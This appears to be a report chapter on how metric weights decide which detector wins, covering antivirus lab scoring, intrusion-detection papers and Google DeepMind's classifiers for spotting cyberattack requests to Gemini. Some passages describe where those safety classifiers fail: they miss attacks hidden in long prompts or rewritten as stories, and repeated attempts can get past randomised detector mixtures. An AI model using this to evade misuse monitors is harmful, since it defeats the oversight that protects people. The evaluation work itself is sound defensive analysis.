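AV-Comparatives gives separate awards for speed, so speed cannot make up for weak protection. The speed test itself uses a weighted sum. For its *Performance Test April 2026* (2026), the lab rated each product on six kinds of task, such as copying files and launching applications, and gave 15 points for "very fast", 10 for "fast", 5 for "mediocre" and 0 for "slow". It added these points, at most 90, to the result of a commercial office benchmark on which a computer without security software scores 100. The impact score is 190 minus this total, so lower is better.

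McAfee came first with 90 points for the tasks and 96.7 for the benchmark, a total of 186.7 and an impact of 3.3. Malwarebytes had the best benchmark result, 97.4, but came twelfth because it got only 75 points for the tasks. Task points range from 65 to 90 and benchmark results only from 86.6 to 97.4, so the tasks have more influence on the order even though both parts have similar maximums. Microsoft's benchmark result was 0.4 better than McAfee's, but it lost 10 task points because two of its ratings were "fast" instead of "very fast".

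Adding different slowdowns together is easier to defend than adding slowdown to missed attacks, since all of them are delays to the same user. The right weights still depend on how often that user copies files or launches programs, and the lab tells readers to weigh the subtests according to their needs. A buyer who wants one product must combine the speed result with the protection award herself. This is hard with a product like Fortect, which has a top award for protection but an impact score of 17.9, more than five times McAfee's.

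### The same products in all three schemes

In spring 2026 the three labs tested many of the same products, with these results:

| Product | AV-TEST, March/April | SE Labs, April–June | AV-Comparatives, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 18 (top label) | 98%, AAA | Advanced+ |
| McAfee | 18 (top label) | 99%, AAA | Advanced |
| TotalAV | 18 (top label) | 91%, AA | Advanced |
| Malwarebytes | 17.5 (top label) | 94%, AA | Tested |
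| Panda | not tested | 98%, AAA | Tested |

Malwarebytes received AV-TEST's top label and AV-Comparatives' lowest award within about two months. It later scored 18 points in August and October 2026, according to AV-TEST's *Malwarebytes Premium*.

The labs disagree partly because they combine results differently, but also because they found very different numbers of false alarms. Malwarebytes raised at most two false alarms on AV-TEST's 1.5 million files, blocked 3 of SE Labs' 100 legitimate items, and raised 23 false alarms on AV-Comparatives' clean files. Panda blocked none of SE Labs' 100 items but raised 54 false alarms at AV-Comparatives.

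The choice of clean files probably accounts for much of this. SE Labs tests a small sample that leans towards popular programs, while AV-Comparatives expects most of the false alarms it finds to be on files that only a few hundred people use. Changing the weights cannot remove such differences. Malwarebytes scored 6 out of 6 for usability at AV-TEST, so it would lose no points there for false alarms even if usability made up the whole score.

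## How often do the weights decide which detector wins?

The weights matter only if other reasonable weights would produce a different winner. A builder can check this with two calculations, one for a pair of detectors and one for all the candidates.

### Tie weights and shares of weightings

For a pair, she finds the weight at which the two candidates tie. Suppose the first candidate leads by a on one metric and the second leads by b on the rest of the score. If that metric has weight w and the rest has weight 1 − w, the first candidate wins when w · a > (1 − w) · b. The two tie at

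w* = b / (a + b)

The 40% threshold between Malwarebytes and Scanguard in SE Labs' test came from the same calculation. After min-max normalisation, detector A leads B by the full range on accuracy, and B leads A by the full range on both false-positive rate and latency, so a and b are both 1. The tie weight is therefore 0.5, and A wins only if accuracy has more than half the weight.

She works out the share of all possible weightings under which each candidate wins. Three weights that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner puts all the weight on one metric. A wins in a smaller triangle at the accuracy corner, with sides half as long and therefore a quarter of the area. B wins in the other three quarters. C's rescaled values are 0.45, 0.43 and 0.40, so its score can't exceed 0.45. It never wins, because the better of A and B always scores at least 0.5. When there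 are many metrics, a program can draw thousands of random weightings and count how often each candidate comes first.

These shares depend on the scales, just as the weights do. When the inaccurate detector D is added to the set, A beats B only if accuracy's weight is above 0.88, so A's share falls from 25% to 1.5%. On the fixed scales used earlier, A's share is about 2.2%. A share is therefore not the probability that a candidate is the right choice.

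Shares are more useful once the builder has ruled out some weightings. Suppose she is sure only that accuracy should weigh at least as much as either of the other two metrics. That leaves a third of the triangle, and A wins in 75% of it, compared with 25% of the whole triangle (on the min-max scales without D). She can narrow the choice this way without having to justify exact weights.

### Google DeepMind's misuse classifiers

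Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published the same comparison of classifiers under two sets of weights. The classifiers were built at Google DeepMind to detect requests to the Gemini language model for help with cyberattacks. Some are language models that classify requests as harmful or not. Others are activation probes, small models that use the internal values Gemini already computes while processing a request, so they add very little computation.

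They measured nine error rates on separate test sets, which fall into three groups:

- the miss rate on five sets of attacks, with a weight of 5
- the false-positive rate on two sets of harmless security questions, such as a request to explain a past data breach, with a weight of 2
- the false-positive rate on two sets of ordinary traffic, one of short prompts and one of very long prompts, with a weight of 50

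The test error is the weighted average of these rates. Kramár and colleagues gave ordinary traffic the largest weight because they wanted the classifiers almost never to flag it but could accept occasional false alarms on security questions.

The weights apply to rates, so if one request in 1,000 is an attack, a 5:50 ratio makes one missed attack as bad as about 100 false alarms on ordinary traffic. In an earlier version, Kramár and colleagues weighted the three groups 1:2:50, which makes a miss as bad as about 20 false alarms. They raised the weight on misses because the earlier weights seemed to produce few false alarms but extremely high miss rates, and they published both sets of results.

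| Classifier | Test error at 5:2:50 | Place out of 16 | Test error at 1:2:50 | Place out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1 | 1.32% | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 2 | 0.94% | 3 (tied) |
| Rolling-window probe | 2.64% | 6 | 0.88% | 2 |
| Rolling-window probe, 20 heads | 2.74% | 7 | 0.87% | 1 |
| Plain attention probe | 3.53% | 9 | 0.94% | 3 (tied) |

An attention probe learns which pieces of the text to focus on and averages over the whole input. The rolling-window probes average over ten pieces at a time and use the highest result, so a short attack is less likely to be missed in a long prompt. The 20-head version has twice as many heads, the components that decide which pieces count.

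Lowering the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1 moves Gemini 2.5 Flash from first place to eighth. The two Gemini models in the table, Flash and Pro, have no adjustable threshold, so their error rates are the same in both comparisons and only the weights can explain why they swap places. Flash misses fewer attacks than Pro on average (11.5% against 19.0%), but it flags more harmless security questions (16.9% against 9.9%) and more ordinary traffic (0.50% against 0.23%). With the other weights kept at 2 and 50, the two models tie when the weight on missed attacks is about 3.7.

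That tie weight assumes the errors are averaged within each group before the weights apply, which is the only way to reproduce the published scores. For Flash, this gives (5 × 11.5 + 2 × 16.9 + 50 × 0.495) / 57, or 2.04%. Taken literally, the paper's printed formula sums over individual test sets and would give 3.14%. It would also count misses more heavily, because five of the nine sets measure them, and the tie weight would fall to about 1.5. Grouping the test sets therefore affects the ranking as a weight would, but the 5:2:50 ratio doesn't show this effect.

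Changing the weights also changes the probes themselves, because Kramár and colleagues used the same weighted error, measured on separate validation data, to set each probe's threshold and to choose the best of its 100 training runs. At 5:2:50, the rolling-window probe misses 16.5% of attacks on average and flags about 1% of ordinary traffic. At 1:2:50, it misses 28.7% and flags 0.29%. With its 5:2:50 error rates, it would have scored about 1.6% under the 1:2:50 weights instead of 0.88%, and finished behind both Gemini models. Most of its rise from sixth place to second comes from this readjustment, which the prompted models can't make.

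The plain attention probe's third place is the most worrying result. Under the 1:2:50 weights, it misses 92% of attacks in long prompts and 60% of those spread over several turns. Each set of attacks carries only a fifth of the weight on misses, so missing every long-prompt attack adds 0.38 points to the score, the same as flagging four more ordinary prompts in every 1,000. The probe flags almost no ordinary traffic, so it ties with Pro.

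If the 1:2:50 error rates stay fixed, four classifiers each win in turn as the miss weight rises from 0 to 5. The plain attention probe wins below about 0.75, the 20-head probe from there to about 1.4, Pro from 1.4 to 3.7, and Flash above that. A real search would readjust the probes at each weight, which would shift these boundaries.

The gaps between the top classifiers are also small relative to the noise. The test set contained 812 long ordinary prompts, and the published rates imply that Flash flagged six of them and Pro two. Under the 5:2:50 weights, Flash leads Pro by 0.17 points, and each extra false alarm on a long prompt lowers a classifier's score by about 0.05 points. Four more false alarms from Flash would have put Pro first. Kramár and colleagues warn that their error bars are wide and mostly overlap. When they resampled their training runs, the rolling-window probe beat a probe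 designed by an automated search only 51% of the time. The plain attention probe's failure on long prompts is far too large to be noise, but the order of the top few classifiers could easily be.

The test error also leaves out running cost, which Kramár and colleagues plot on a separate axis. Flash ranks first at 5:2:50 only if the builder doesn't mind paying for a second language model to read every request.

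### Rankings that stayed the same

In other studies, the same candidate won whichever weights the researchers tried. Shaheen, Alzyadat and Alhroob (2026), in *LARO-IDS*, chose between intrusion detectors for internet-connected devices. Their score is a weighted sum of normalised objectives: macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class), three measures of how well a model handles attack families left out of its training, and prediction latency.

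A random forest called RF_03_regularized would have won on macro-F1 alone. A smaller one, RF_01_fast, had the best weighted score whether Shaheen and colleagues prioritised performance, robustness, the needs of small devices, or none of these. Its macro-F1 was only 0.0015 lower, its latency was 46% lower, it took up half as much space, and it did slightly better on average on the unseen attack families.

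The tie-weight formula shows why the weights had so little effect. If macro-F1 is a fraction and latency is a share of the slower model's latency, RF_03_regularized leads RF_01_fast by 0.0015 on macro-F1 and trails it by 0.464 on latency. In a score with only these two terms, RF_03_regularized would win only if macro-F1 had a weight above 0.997. Min-max scaling could lower that figure a lot if all the candidates had nearly the same macro-F1, but RF_01_fast won even in the scenario that favoured performance. The smaller forest nearly dominates the larger one, so a builder would need an unusual reason to prefer the larger one.

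Sometimes the weights could not have changed the ranking at all. Nawasra and Abualkibash (2026), in *A Deployment-Aware Feasibility Framework for Machine Learning-Based IoT Intrusion Detection*, propose a Deployment Feasibility Score, which rates how hard a model is to run on a given kind of hardware. It gives each model a rating from 1 (very low demand) to 5 (very high demand) for computation, memory and latency, and adds them with weights that sum to 1. Lower totals are better. Their example has three models:

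| Model | Computation | Memory | Latency | Total for any weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve Bayes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random forest | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Convolutional neural network | 5 | 4 | 4 | between 4 and 5 |

For small devices at the edge of the network, the weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Nawasra and Abualkibash tested two alternatives, (0.35, 0.35, 0.30) and (0.45, 0.30, 0.25), found the same order each time, and concluded that the score was robust. However, Naïve Bayes has the same rating on every component, so its weighted average is always 1. The random forest's is always 3, and the neural network's is always 4 plus the weight on computation. No weights could have changed the order, so the test could not have found a problem. (Two of the neural network's three totals in that test are also wrong. The formula gives 4.40 and 4.45 for the original weights and the second alternative,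 but the paper prints 4.45 and 4.50.)

In the same example, Nawasra and Abualkibash use different weights for edge devices, gateways and cloud servers, and they recommend running deep models in the cloud. But the neural network's cloud total is 4.25, which is low feasibility on their own scale. They define a rating as a model's demand relative to what the hardware can provide, so it should fall when the model moves to a larger machine. The example keeps the ratings fixed and changes only the weights, which can't bring the network's total below 4. The score also leaves out how many attacks a model detects, so it can only rank models by the resources they need.

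### Rankings and detectors that moved

Weights had a larger effect in a tool that ranks software vulnerabilities. *CAPE* (Podder, Koscinski and Ray, 2026) scores each known vulnerability in a program's dependencies by its published severity, whether the program can reach the affected component, whether the faulty code is installed, and how central the component is to the program. The weights are 0.318, 0.261, 0.227 and 0.193, and come from the Analytic Hierarchy Process, the pairwise comparison method described earlier.

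They tested these weights on 30 open-source projects with 6,138 reported vulnerabilities. For each project, they halved one weight or raised it by half, rescaled the others and compared the new ranking with the original using Kendall's rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings order every pair the same way, and 0.90 means about one pair in 20 has swapped places (ignoring ties). They treated 0.90 as the threshold for a stable ranking.

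| Weight changed | Projects below 0.90 when halved | Projects below 0.90 when raised by half | Lowest correlation when halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 0.829 |
| Reachability | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0.926 |
| Faulty code installed | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0.852 |
| Centrality | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0.760 |

The main text reports that the median correlation was at least 0.93 for every weight and treats this as support for the chosen weights. The appendix describes the less stable cases but overstates them slightly. It says that halving severity or centrality moves more than a third of projects below 0.90, but the figures are 27% and 33%. A median of 0.94 doesn't help a team whose project is one of the ten that changed, and a correlation over the whole list doesn't show whether the first few vulnerabilities they would fix have changed.

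The four weights differ in importance because two kinds of evidence, reachability and installed code, affect the score largely outside the weighted sum. Podder and colleagues multiply the score by 0.40 if they can trace the vulnerability to a code fix but find no route from the program to the component. If the faulty code is installed, they raise the score to at least 0.80. These rules apply whatever the weights are. Reachability and installed code also take only a few values, so many vulnerabilities have the same evidence on both. Severity and centrality then decide the order among those vulnerabilities, so their weights matter more.

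Podder and colleagues also tried 969 weightings on one project with 161 vulnerabilities to see which gave the best ranking. Many tied for a perfect score, so they kept their original weights. The best weightings put most of their weight on installed code, partly because the grades used to judge the rankings were themselves based on installed code and reachability. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much a security team should care about severity.

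*IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses weights to train an intrusion detector rather than to rank finished ones. The detector learns rules describing normal traffic and flags whatever fits none of them. Its training minimises a weighted sum of five terms, some of which conflict. For example, one term tightens the rules around dense clusters of normal traffic, while another stops the rules from becoming so narrow that they reject harmless variations. Changing the weights therefore produces a different detector.

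Fu and colleagues first varied each of the five weights separately and found a range for each in which F1 stayed above 98%. Then they varied all five together, using 256 combinations spread evenly over the possible values. F1 ranged from 86.12% to 98.87%, with a median of 94.16%. The default weights gave 99.65%. Only 30 combinations reached 97%, and 25 fell below 90%.

ContraMTD, the strongest rival trained only on normal traffic, had an F1 of 94.14% on the same data set. IDSForge leads it by 5.5 points with the default weights but only matches it with a median weighting, so someone who adopted IDSForge and chose weights casually would have roughly an even chance of doing worse than ContraMTD. The advantage isn't necessarily an accident, because the default weights may suit other data too, but ContraMTD might also do better with tuning.

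Varying one weight at a time missed most of this, because the effects of the weights depend on each other. F1 was 92.1% with too little weight on the term that keeps rules wide and too much on the term that tightens them, and 94.0% with the opposite combination. A builder could avoid both combinations by adjusting the two weights together.

### How far to move the weights

A sensitivity test can miss a change of winner if it covers too narrow a range of weights. Suppose the builder of A, B and C starts with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on the min-max scales and moves the accuracy weight by 0.05 in each direction, as Nawasra and Abualkibash did with theirs. A wins at 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, so she might report a stable result, but B wins at 0.49. Her colleagues would learn more from the tie weight of 0.5 than from the three tests, because anyone who thinks accuracy deserves less than half the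 weight would know that they disagree with the choice.

Before testing any weights, it helps to count the candidates that no other candidate dominates. In the Deployment Feasibility Score example there is only one, Naïve Bayes, so any positive weights select it. Among the 15 classifiers that Kramár and colleagues compared at 1:2:50, 11 are undominated on the three averaged error rates. With that many undominated candidates, changing the weights will often change the winner, and the differences between neighbouring candidates may be smaller than the noise. The weights matter less when one candidate is much better on several metrics and only slightly worse on the rest, as RF_01_fast was.

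How much the weights matter depends on more than the number of detectors. A and B are only two candidates, but each is far ahead of the other on a different measure, so the choice between them depends heavily on the weights. A long list of nearly identical detectors may change order constantly without much consequence for the user, so it helps to look at the winners' error rates as well as their names. A swap between two probes whose scores differ by 0.01 points hardly matters, but a weighting that promotes a probe missing 92% of long-prompt attacks does.

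The range of weights tested should include at least those the team has seriously considered. Kramár and colleagues used miss weights of both 1 and 5, and Gemini Flash and Pro tie at a weight of 3.7. If they had tested only weights from 4.5 to 5.5, Flash would have been ahead of Pro at every weight.

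## Which good detectors can no weighted sum select?

Neither detector A nor detector B dominates detector C, but no positive weights on accuracy, false-positive rate and latency can give C the highest total. This is because of where C's scores lie relative to those of A and B.

### How a weighted sum picks a winner

On a plot of detectors' error rate (100% minus accuracy) against latency, the lower left corner is best. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the ratio of the weights sets its slope. A builder can find the winner by starting with a line below and to the left of every detector and sliding it towards them, without turning it, until it touches one. Provost and Fawcett's line for expected cost works the same way on the ROC plot. With three objectives, the line becomes a plane. Akhter, Fährmann and colleagues (2024), in *Common Pitfalls to Avoid While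 Using Multiobjective Optimization in Machine Learning*, describe the weighted sum as pushing such a plane as far as it will go against the set of attainable results.

No weighted sum can select a detector that sits in a dent between two others, because a plane of equal scores moving in from outside touches one of its neighbours first, whatever the plane's slope. The outer edge without its dents is the convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points. Akhter and colleagues warn that a front without dents can appear to have them on a non-linear scale, so a builder should look for dents on linear axes, even if she usually plots false-positive rates or latency logarithmically.

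*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2025) gives the example of enclosing a large rectangular area with little fencing. For any length of fence, a square encloses the most area, so squares of every size are Pareto-optimal. A weighted sum gives a square with side s the score w1 · s² − w2 · 4s. This score is U-shaped in s, so if sides can be at most 10 metres, the highest score always goes to either the 10-metre square or no field at all. With equal weights, the slope of the score is zero at the 2-metre square, but that square has the lowest score of any.

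Two theorems make this precise. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) state both in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, a study of methods for designing structures:

- If all the weights are positive, the candidate with the best weighted sum is Pareto-optimal.
- If the front is convex, meaning that it has no dents, there are weights that select each Pareto-optimal candidate. If it is not convex, some candidates may be out of reach.

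In *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, Súkeník and Lampert (2022) credit the result on positive weights to Geoffrion (1968) and the convexity condition to Censor (1977).

On a convex front, selecting some candidates may require a weight of zero. This is risky because if latency has no weight, two detectors with the same accuracy and FPR tie even if one is ten times slower. Geoffrion's condition of proper efficiency avoids this problem. A candidate meets it if there is a finite limit on how much any switch could gain on one objective per unit lost on another. On a convex front, positive weights can select every such candidate. In a finite list of detectors, every Pareto-optimal one meets the condition because there are only finitely many switches. In practice, positive weights can put a detector on the list first, perhaps in a tie, exactly when no mixture of the listed detectors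 dominates it.

### Why no weights select C

Suppose each detector takes its listed latency on every item, and the builder sends each item to A or B at random with equal probability.

| Option | Error rate | FPR | Mean latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 3.0% | 40 ms |
| B | 3.1% | 0.2% | 5 ms |
| Half A, half B | 2.55% | 1.6% | 22.5 ms |
| C | 2.6% | 1.8% | 26 ms |

The mixture beats C in all three columns, so its weighted total is better than C's for any positive weights. That total is the average of A's and B's totals, and an average can't be better than both numbers, so at least one of A and B must also have a better total than C. Changing units or applying min-max scaling doesn't affect the argument.

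The half-and-half mixture misses slightly more attacks than C, 3.5% against 3.4%. Sending 55% of items to A lowers the miss rate to 3.25%, with an FPR of 1.74% and a mean latency of 24.25 ms, so this mixture is better than C on all three measures.

C is almost selectable. If it had caught three more of the 1,000 attacks in the test set, its accuracy would be 97.55%, and min-max weights of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 would put it first. Luck in the test set can therefore decide which detectors a weighted sum can select, and it also affects which ones look Pareto-optimal. Súkeník and Lampert prove that every truly Pareto-optimal model has a close counterpart among those that look Pareto-optimal on the data, but a model that looks Pareto-optimal on the data may have no close counterpart among the truly Pareto-optimal ones.

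The misuse classifiers that Kramár and colleagues tested at Google DeepMind include a real case. At the 5:2:50 weights, no other classifier on their list dominates the rolling-window probe with 20 heads on the three averaged error rates. A mixture does, however, if it sends a third of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the rest to an attention probe that they also trained on long prompts:

| Classifier | Attacks missed | Security questions flagged | Ordinary traffic flagged |
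|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 9.9% | 0.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 15.8% | 6.0% | 0.89% |
| One third Pro, two thirds attention probe | 16.8% | 7.3% | 0.67% |
| Rolling-window probe, 20 heads | 20.6% | 7.6% | 0.75% |

No positive weights on these three rates could put the 20-head probe first while the thresholds stay fixed. Its first place at 1:2:50 came with a different threshold and training run. The mixture costs more to run because a large language model reads a third of the requests, so it would no longer dominate the probe if the builder counted running cost as a fourth objective.

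### Evenly spaced weights give uneven choices

Builders sometimes run a search many times with different weights to map out the trade-offs. This misses every candidate in a dent, and even when there are no dents, evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced solutions. Das and Dennis (1997) explain why in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*. The weights set the slope of the line, and the winner is the point where the front has that slope. Where the front curves sharply, many slopes lead to nearly the same point, and where it is almost straight, a small change of slope moves the winner a long way.

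For example, suppose the front consists of all detectors whose FPR and miss rate, both in percent, multiply to 1. One has an FPR of 2% and a miss rate of 0.5%, another has 1% for both, and so on. Minimising w · FPR + (1 − w) · miss rate selects the detector with

FPR = √((1 − w) / w)

Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 give FPRs of 3.0%, 2.0%, 1.5%, 1.2% and 1.0%. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the FPR by one percentage point, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers it by only about 0.2 points. Selecting a detector with an FPR above 3% requires a weight below 0.1.

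Using a finer grid of weights soon takes a lot of computation. Akhter and colleagues point out that the number of weightings grows exponentially with the number of objectives. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 weightings for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five, and each one needs its own search. Botros, Wilde and colleagues, who work on robot planning, compute a small set of weights whose solutions come close to the best solution for any other weights. This takes fewer searches, but it still can't select detectors that lie in a dent.

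Dents may be common where a front combines different kinds of design. De Weer and colleagues found that fronts for load-bearing structures combined pieces of several local fronts, each from a different family of shapes, and could have dents and gaps. A similar pattern seems likely when a builder compares decision trees, neural networks and language models, because each family has its own trade-off curve and the combined front can bend inwards where two curves meet.

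### Is it a loss to miss C?

A weighted sum's failure to select C isn't a problem if the builder can mix detectors and cares only about averages, because the mixture of A and B then performs better than C. Provost and Fawcett use the same reasoning when they advise keeping every detector that could have the lowest cost under some conditions. Expected cost is an average, and only detectors on the convex hull can minimise it.

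Kramár and colleagues use mixing in a cascade, which runs a cheap probe first and sends the uncertain cases to a Gemini model. The cascade classifies a request as harmless if its probe score is below a lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above an upper one. Scores in between count as uncertain. Each pair of thresholds gives one running cost and one error rate, so testing many pairs produces a scatter of points. An operator who randomly assigns 30% of requests to one pair and 70% to another gets a cost and an error rate on the straight line between their two points. The best achievable curve of error against cost is therefore the lower convex hull of the scatter.

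To compute this curve, Kramár and colleagues start with Gemini deciding every request. They then hand requests to the probe, working inward from the lowest and highest probe scores. Each handover saves a call to Gemini and can raise or lower the error, because the probe is sometimes right where Gemini is wrong. They take the convex hull of the error changes at each end, then combine the segments from both ends, starting with those that add the least error per call saved.

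The corners of the curve are single pairs of thresholds, and only the stretches between corners need random choices. Any weighted sum of cost and error has its minimum at a corner, and so does the error alone, so the cascade with the lowest error needs no randomising. One cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. (The share of requests that Flash handles at the lowest-error point is 8% in one part of the paper and about 3% in another.)

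### When a mixture cannot replace C

Mixing fails when a requirement applies to individual items. Suppose at least 99% of verdicts must take no more than 30 ms. C passes because it takes 26 ms for every item. The half-and-half mixture has a mean of only 22.5 ms, but it fails because A takes 40 ms for half the items. The builder could send fewer than 1% of items to A, but the mixture would then miss about 6% of attacks, compared with 3.4% for C. C is clearly the best choice here, but no weighted sum of accuracy, FPR and mean latency would select it.

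Attackers can also exploit random choices by trying again. An attack that gets past B but not A has a 50% chance of getting past the mixture on each attempt, and a 97% chance of getting through at least once in five attempts. Against someone who can retry freely, the mixture in effect misses every attack that either detector misses, which is at least 6% of attacks rather than 3.5%. Kramár and colleagues raise this concern about misuse classifiers, citing work on "Best-of-N jailbreaking", in which attackers repeat a request until one version succeeds. They also find fixed thresholds easier to implement and debug.

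An operator can partly defend against repeated attempts by blocking an account after its first alarm. She could also let a secret function of the file's contents choose the detector, so that the same file always goes to the same one, but an attacker could get around that by changing a byte and submitting the file again.

### Chebyshev scalarisation

To get C from a single score, a builder needs a different formula. Chebyshev scalarisation scores each candidate by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal:

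score = max over all objectives i of w_i · |f_i − z_i|

Here f_i is the candidate's value on objective i, z_i is the ideal value, w_i is the weight, and the lowest score wins. If the ideal point combines the best accuracy, FPR and latency among A, B and C, min-max scaling and weights of 1 give:

| Option | Accuracy shortfall | FPR shortfall | Latency shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
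| B | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Half A, half B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

C is the best of the three detectors because it has no severe weakness. The mixture is better still, so C is the right choice only if the builder can't or won't use the mixture.

On a plot of two objectives, points with the same weighted sum form a straight line, but points with the same Chebyshev score form a right-angled corner, which can fit into a dent in the front. Emmerich and Deutz state that for every point on the front, whatever the front's shape, some set of weights selects it. To select a particular detector, we can set each weight to 1 divided by the detector's shortfall on that objective, so that all its weighted shortfalls equal 1. A rival with a score below 1 would have a smaller shortfall on every objective and would therefore dominate the detector, which is impossible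 if the detector is on the front. The ideal point must be slightly better than the detector on every objective to avoid division by zero.

### A search that minimised its worst error

Kramár and colleagues used a score of this kind when they had AlphaEvolve design new probes. The score was the maximum of five weighted error rates, so the ideal point was zero errors of every type. The last column (1 divided by the weight) gives the error rate at which each term reaches 1.

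| Error rate | Weight | Rate that scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False positives on ordinary short prompts | 200 | 0.5% |
| False positives on long prompts | 40 | 2.5% |
| False positives on harmless security questions | 6.7 | 15% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 4 | 25% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 4 | 25% |

The five weights act as targets, and a probe scores below 1 only if it meets all of them. Good results elsewhere are therefore much less likely to mask a serious weakness. Under the 1:2:50 average, the plain attention probe scored close to the 20-head probe despite missing most attacks in long prompts. With the five weights, the same test results give the plain probe 3.69 and the 20-head probe 0.71.

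The maximum covers only the five error rates included in it. The 20-head probe also missed 70% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, but that rate isn't one of the five.

The search tried about 2,500 designs, starting from an attention probe, and closed roughly half the gap between that probe's test error and a perfect result. It independently found that a probe should take the highest-scoring piece of a long prompt. Kramár and colleagues think much of the early improvement was luck, because some training runs happened to suit the score. They later retrained the best design, and it ranked fifth of 16 by the 5:2:50 average. They had switched to that average after this early search, so the ranking is weak evidence about which kind of score guides a search better.

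### What a Chebyshev score still needs

A Chebyshev score needs weights, scales and an ideal point, so the builder faces the same decisions as with a weighted sum. Adding the inaccurate detector D cuts B's accuracy shortfall from 1.00 to 0.14, and B then beats C by 0.14 to 0.60. B also wins on the fixed scales used earlier, with 0.31 against 0.52 for C and 0.80 for A. A Chebyshev score can select C only if the scales treat a loss of about one point of accuracy as a serious weakness.

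The maximum also depends only on the worst shortfall. If C's FPR fell from 1.8% to 0.5%, its score would stay at 0.60 because latency is its worst objective. The score can also be the same for a detector and one that it dominates. Detector E, with an accuracy of 97.35%, an FPR of 1.85% and a latency of 26 ms, is worse than C on two objectives and equal on the third, but it also scores 0.60. The usual fix, which Emmerich and Deutz call the augmented Chebyshev distance, adds a very small multiple of the sum of all the objectives. Adding 0.01 times the sum of the shortfalls gives C 0.6172 and E 0.6178, which correctly ranks C ahead of E.

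Training by gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps, has a related problem. At each step the maximum responds only to the worst objective, and which objective that is can change abruptly. A smooth version replaces the maximum with

μ · log(Σ exp(w_i · (f_i − z_i) / μ))

where a smaller μ brings the result closer to the true maximum. With μ = 0.1, the scores are 1.07 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.68 for C. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, use the smooth form to train programs that allocate resources in a simulated city, where some of the fronts have dents. A builder who is only ranking finished detectors can use the plain maximum.

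De Weer and colleagues compared the weighted sum, the constraint method (which optimises one objective while limiting the others) and the Pascoletti–Serafini method on trade-offs between pairs of objectives, such as a structure's volume and its maximum stress. The Pascoletti–Serafini method starts from a reference point a and a direction r, and looks for the candidate with the smallest t that satisfies f_i ≤ a_i + t · r_i on every objective. A candidate's smallest t is its largest value of (f_i − a_i) / r_i, so the method is a Chebyshev score with weights 1 / r_i and no absolute value. It handled dents, gaps and sharp bends in the front well. The weighted sum and the constraint method could leave clusters of similar designs with gaps between them, depending on the front's shape.

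## How does a Pareto search work, and does it beat a weighted sum?

A Chebyshev score can select detector C, but the builder still has to set the weights before the search starts. A Pareto search keeps the objectives separate, compares candidates by dominance and returns a set of trade-offs, so it needs no weights up front. The best-known example is NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that Kalyanmoy Deb and three colleagues published in 2002.

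### One round of NSGA-II

NSGA-II starts with a population of N candidates and creates N offspring by crossover and mutation. It measures every candidate on every objective, then chooses the N survivors from parents and offspring together, so a worse child never replaces a better parent.

To choose the next generation, the algorithm sorts the candidates into layers. Layer 1 contains the candidates that no other candidate dominates. Layer 2 contains those that no other candidate dominates once layer 1 is removed, and so on. The algorithm then adds one layer at a time to the next generation, starting with layer 1, until it reaches a layer that doesn't fit.

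For that layer, it computes a crowding distance, which measures how much empty space surrounds each candidate. On each objective, it sorts the layer's members, takes the gap between a candidate's two neighbours and divides it by the layer's range. The crowding distance is the sum of these values over all objectives. A candidate at either end of any objective gets an infinite distance. The candidates with the largest distances survive.

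Suppose six detectors are competing for three places in the population. D is the inaccurate detector from the normalisation example, E is the slightly worse version of C, and F is new. The table uses the miss rate instead of accuracy because accuracy already counts false positives.

| Detector | Miss rate | FPR | Latency | Layer | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 3.0% | 40 ms | 1 | infinite |
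| B | 6.0% | 0.2% | 5 ms | 1 | infinite |
| C | 3.4% | 1.8% | 26 ms | 1 | 2.31 |
| F | 2.4% | 2.4% | 33 ms | 1 | 1.31 |
| D | 19.5% | 0.5% | 10 ms | 2 | – |
| E | 3.45% | 1.85% | 26 ms | 2 | – |

B dominates D, and C dominates E, which leaves A, B, C and F in layer 1. Only three places are available, so the algorithm chooses by crowding distance. C's neighbours on miss rate are F and B, which are 3.6 points apart in a range of 5.0, a normalised gap of 0.72. The same calculation for C gives 0.79 on FPR and 0.80 on latency. F is closer to its neighbours than C is on all three objectives, so the algorithm drops F and keeps A, B and C.

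NSGA-II chooses parents for the next offspring by drawing candidates in pairs and picking the one in the better layer, or the less crowded one if both are in the same layer. After a fixed number of generations, it returns layer 1. C can survive to the end, although no weighted sum would select it.

Dominance depends only on the order of the values, so recording latency in seconds or milliseconds makes no difference. It also ignores some kinds of double counting. If a search already minimises both FPR and miss rate, adding accuracy as a third objective never changes which candidate dominates which, because a detector that is at least as good on both error rates must be at least as accurate. In a weighted sum, the same addition changes the exchange rate. (It does change the crowding distances.)

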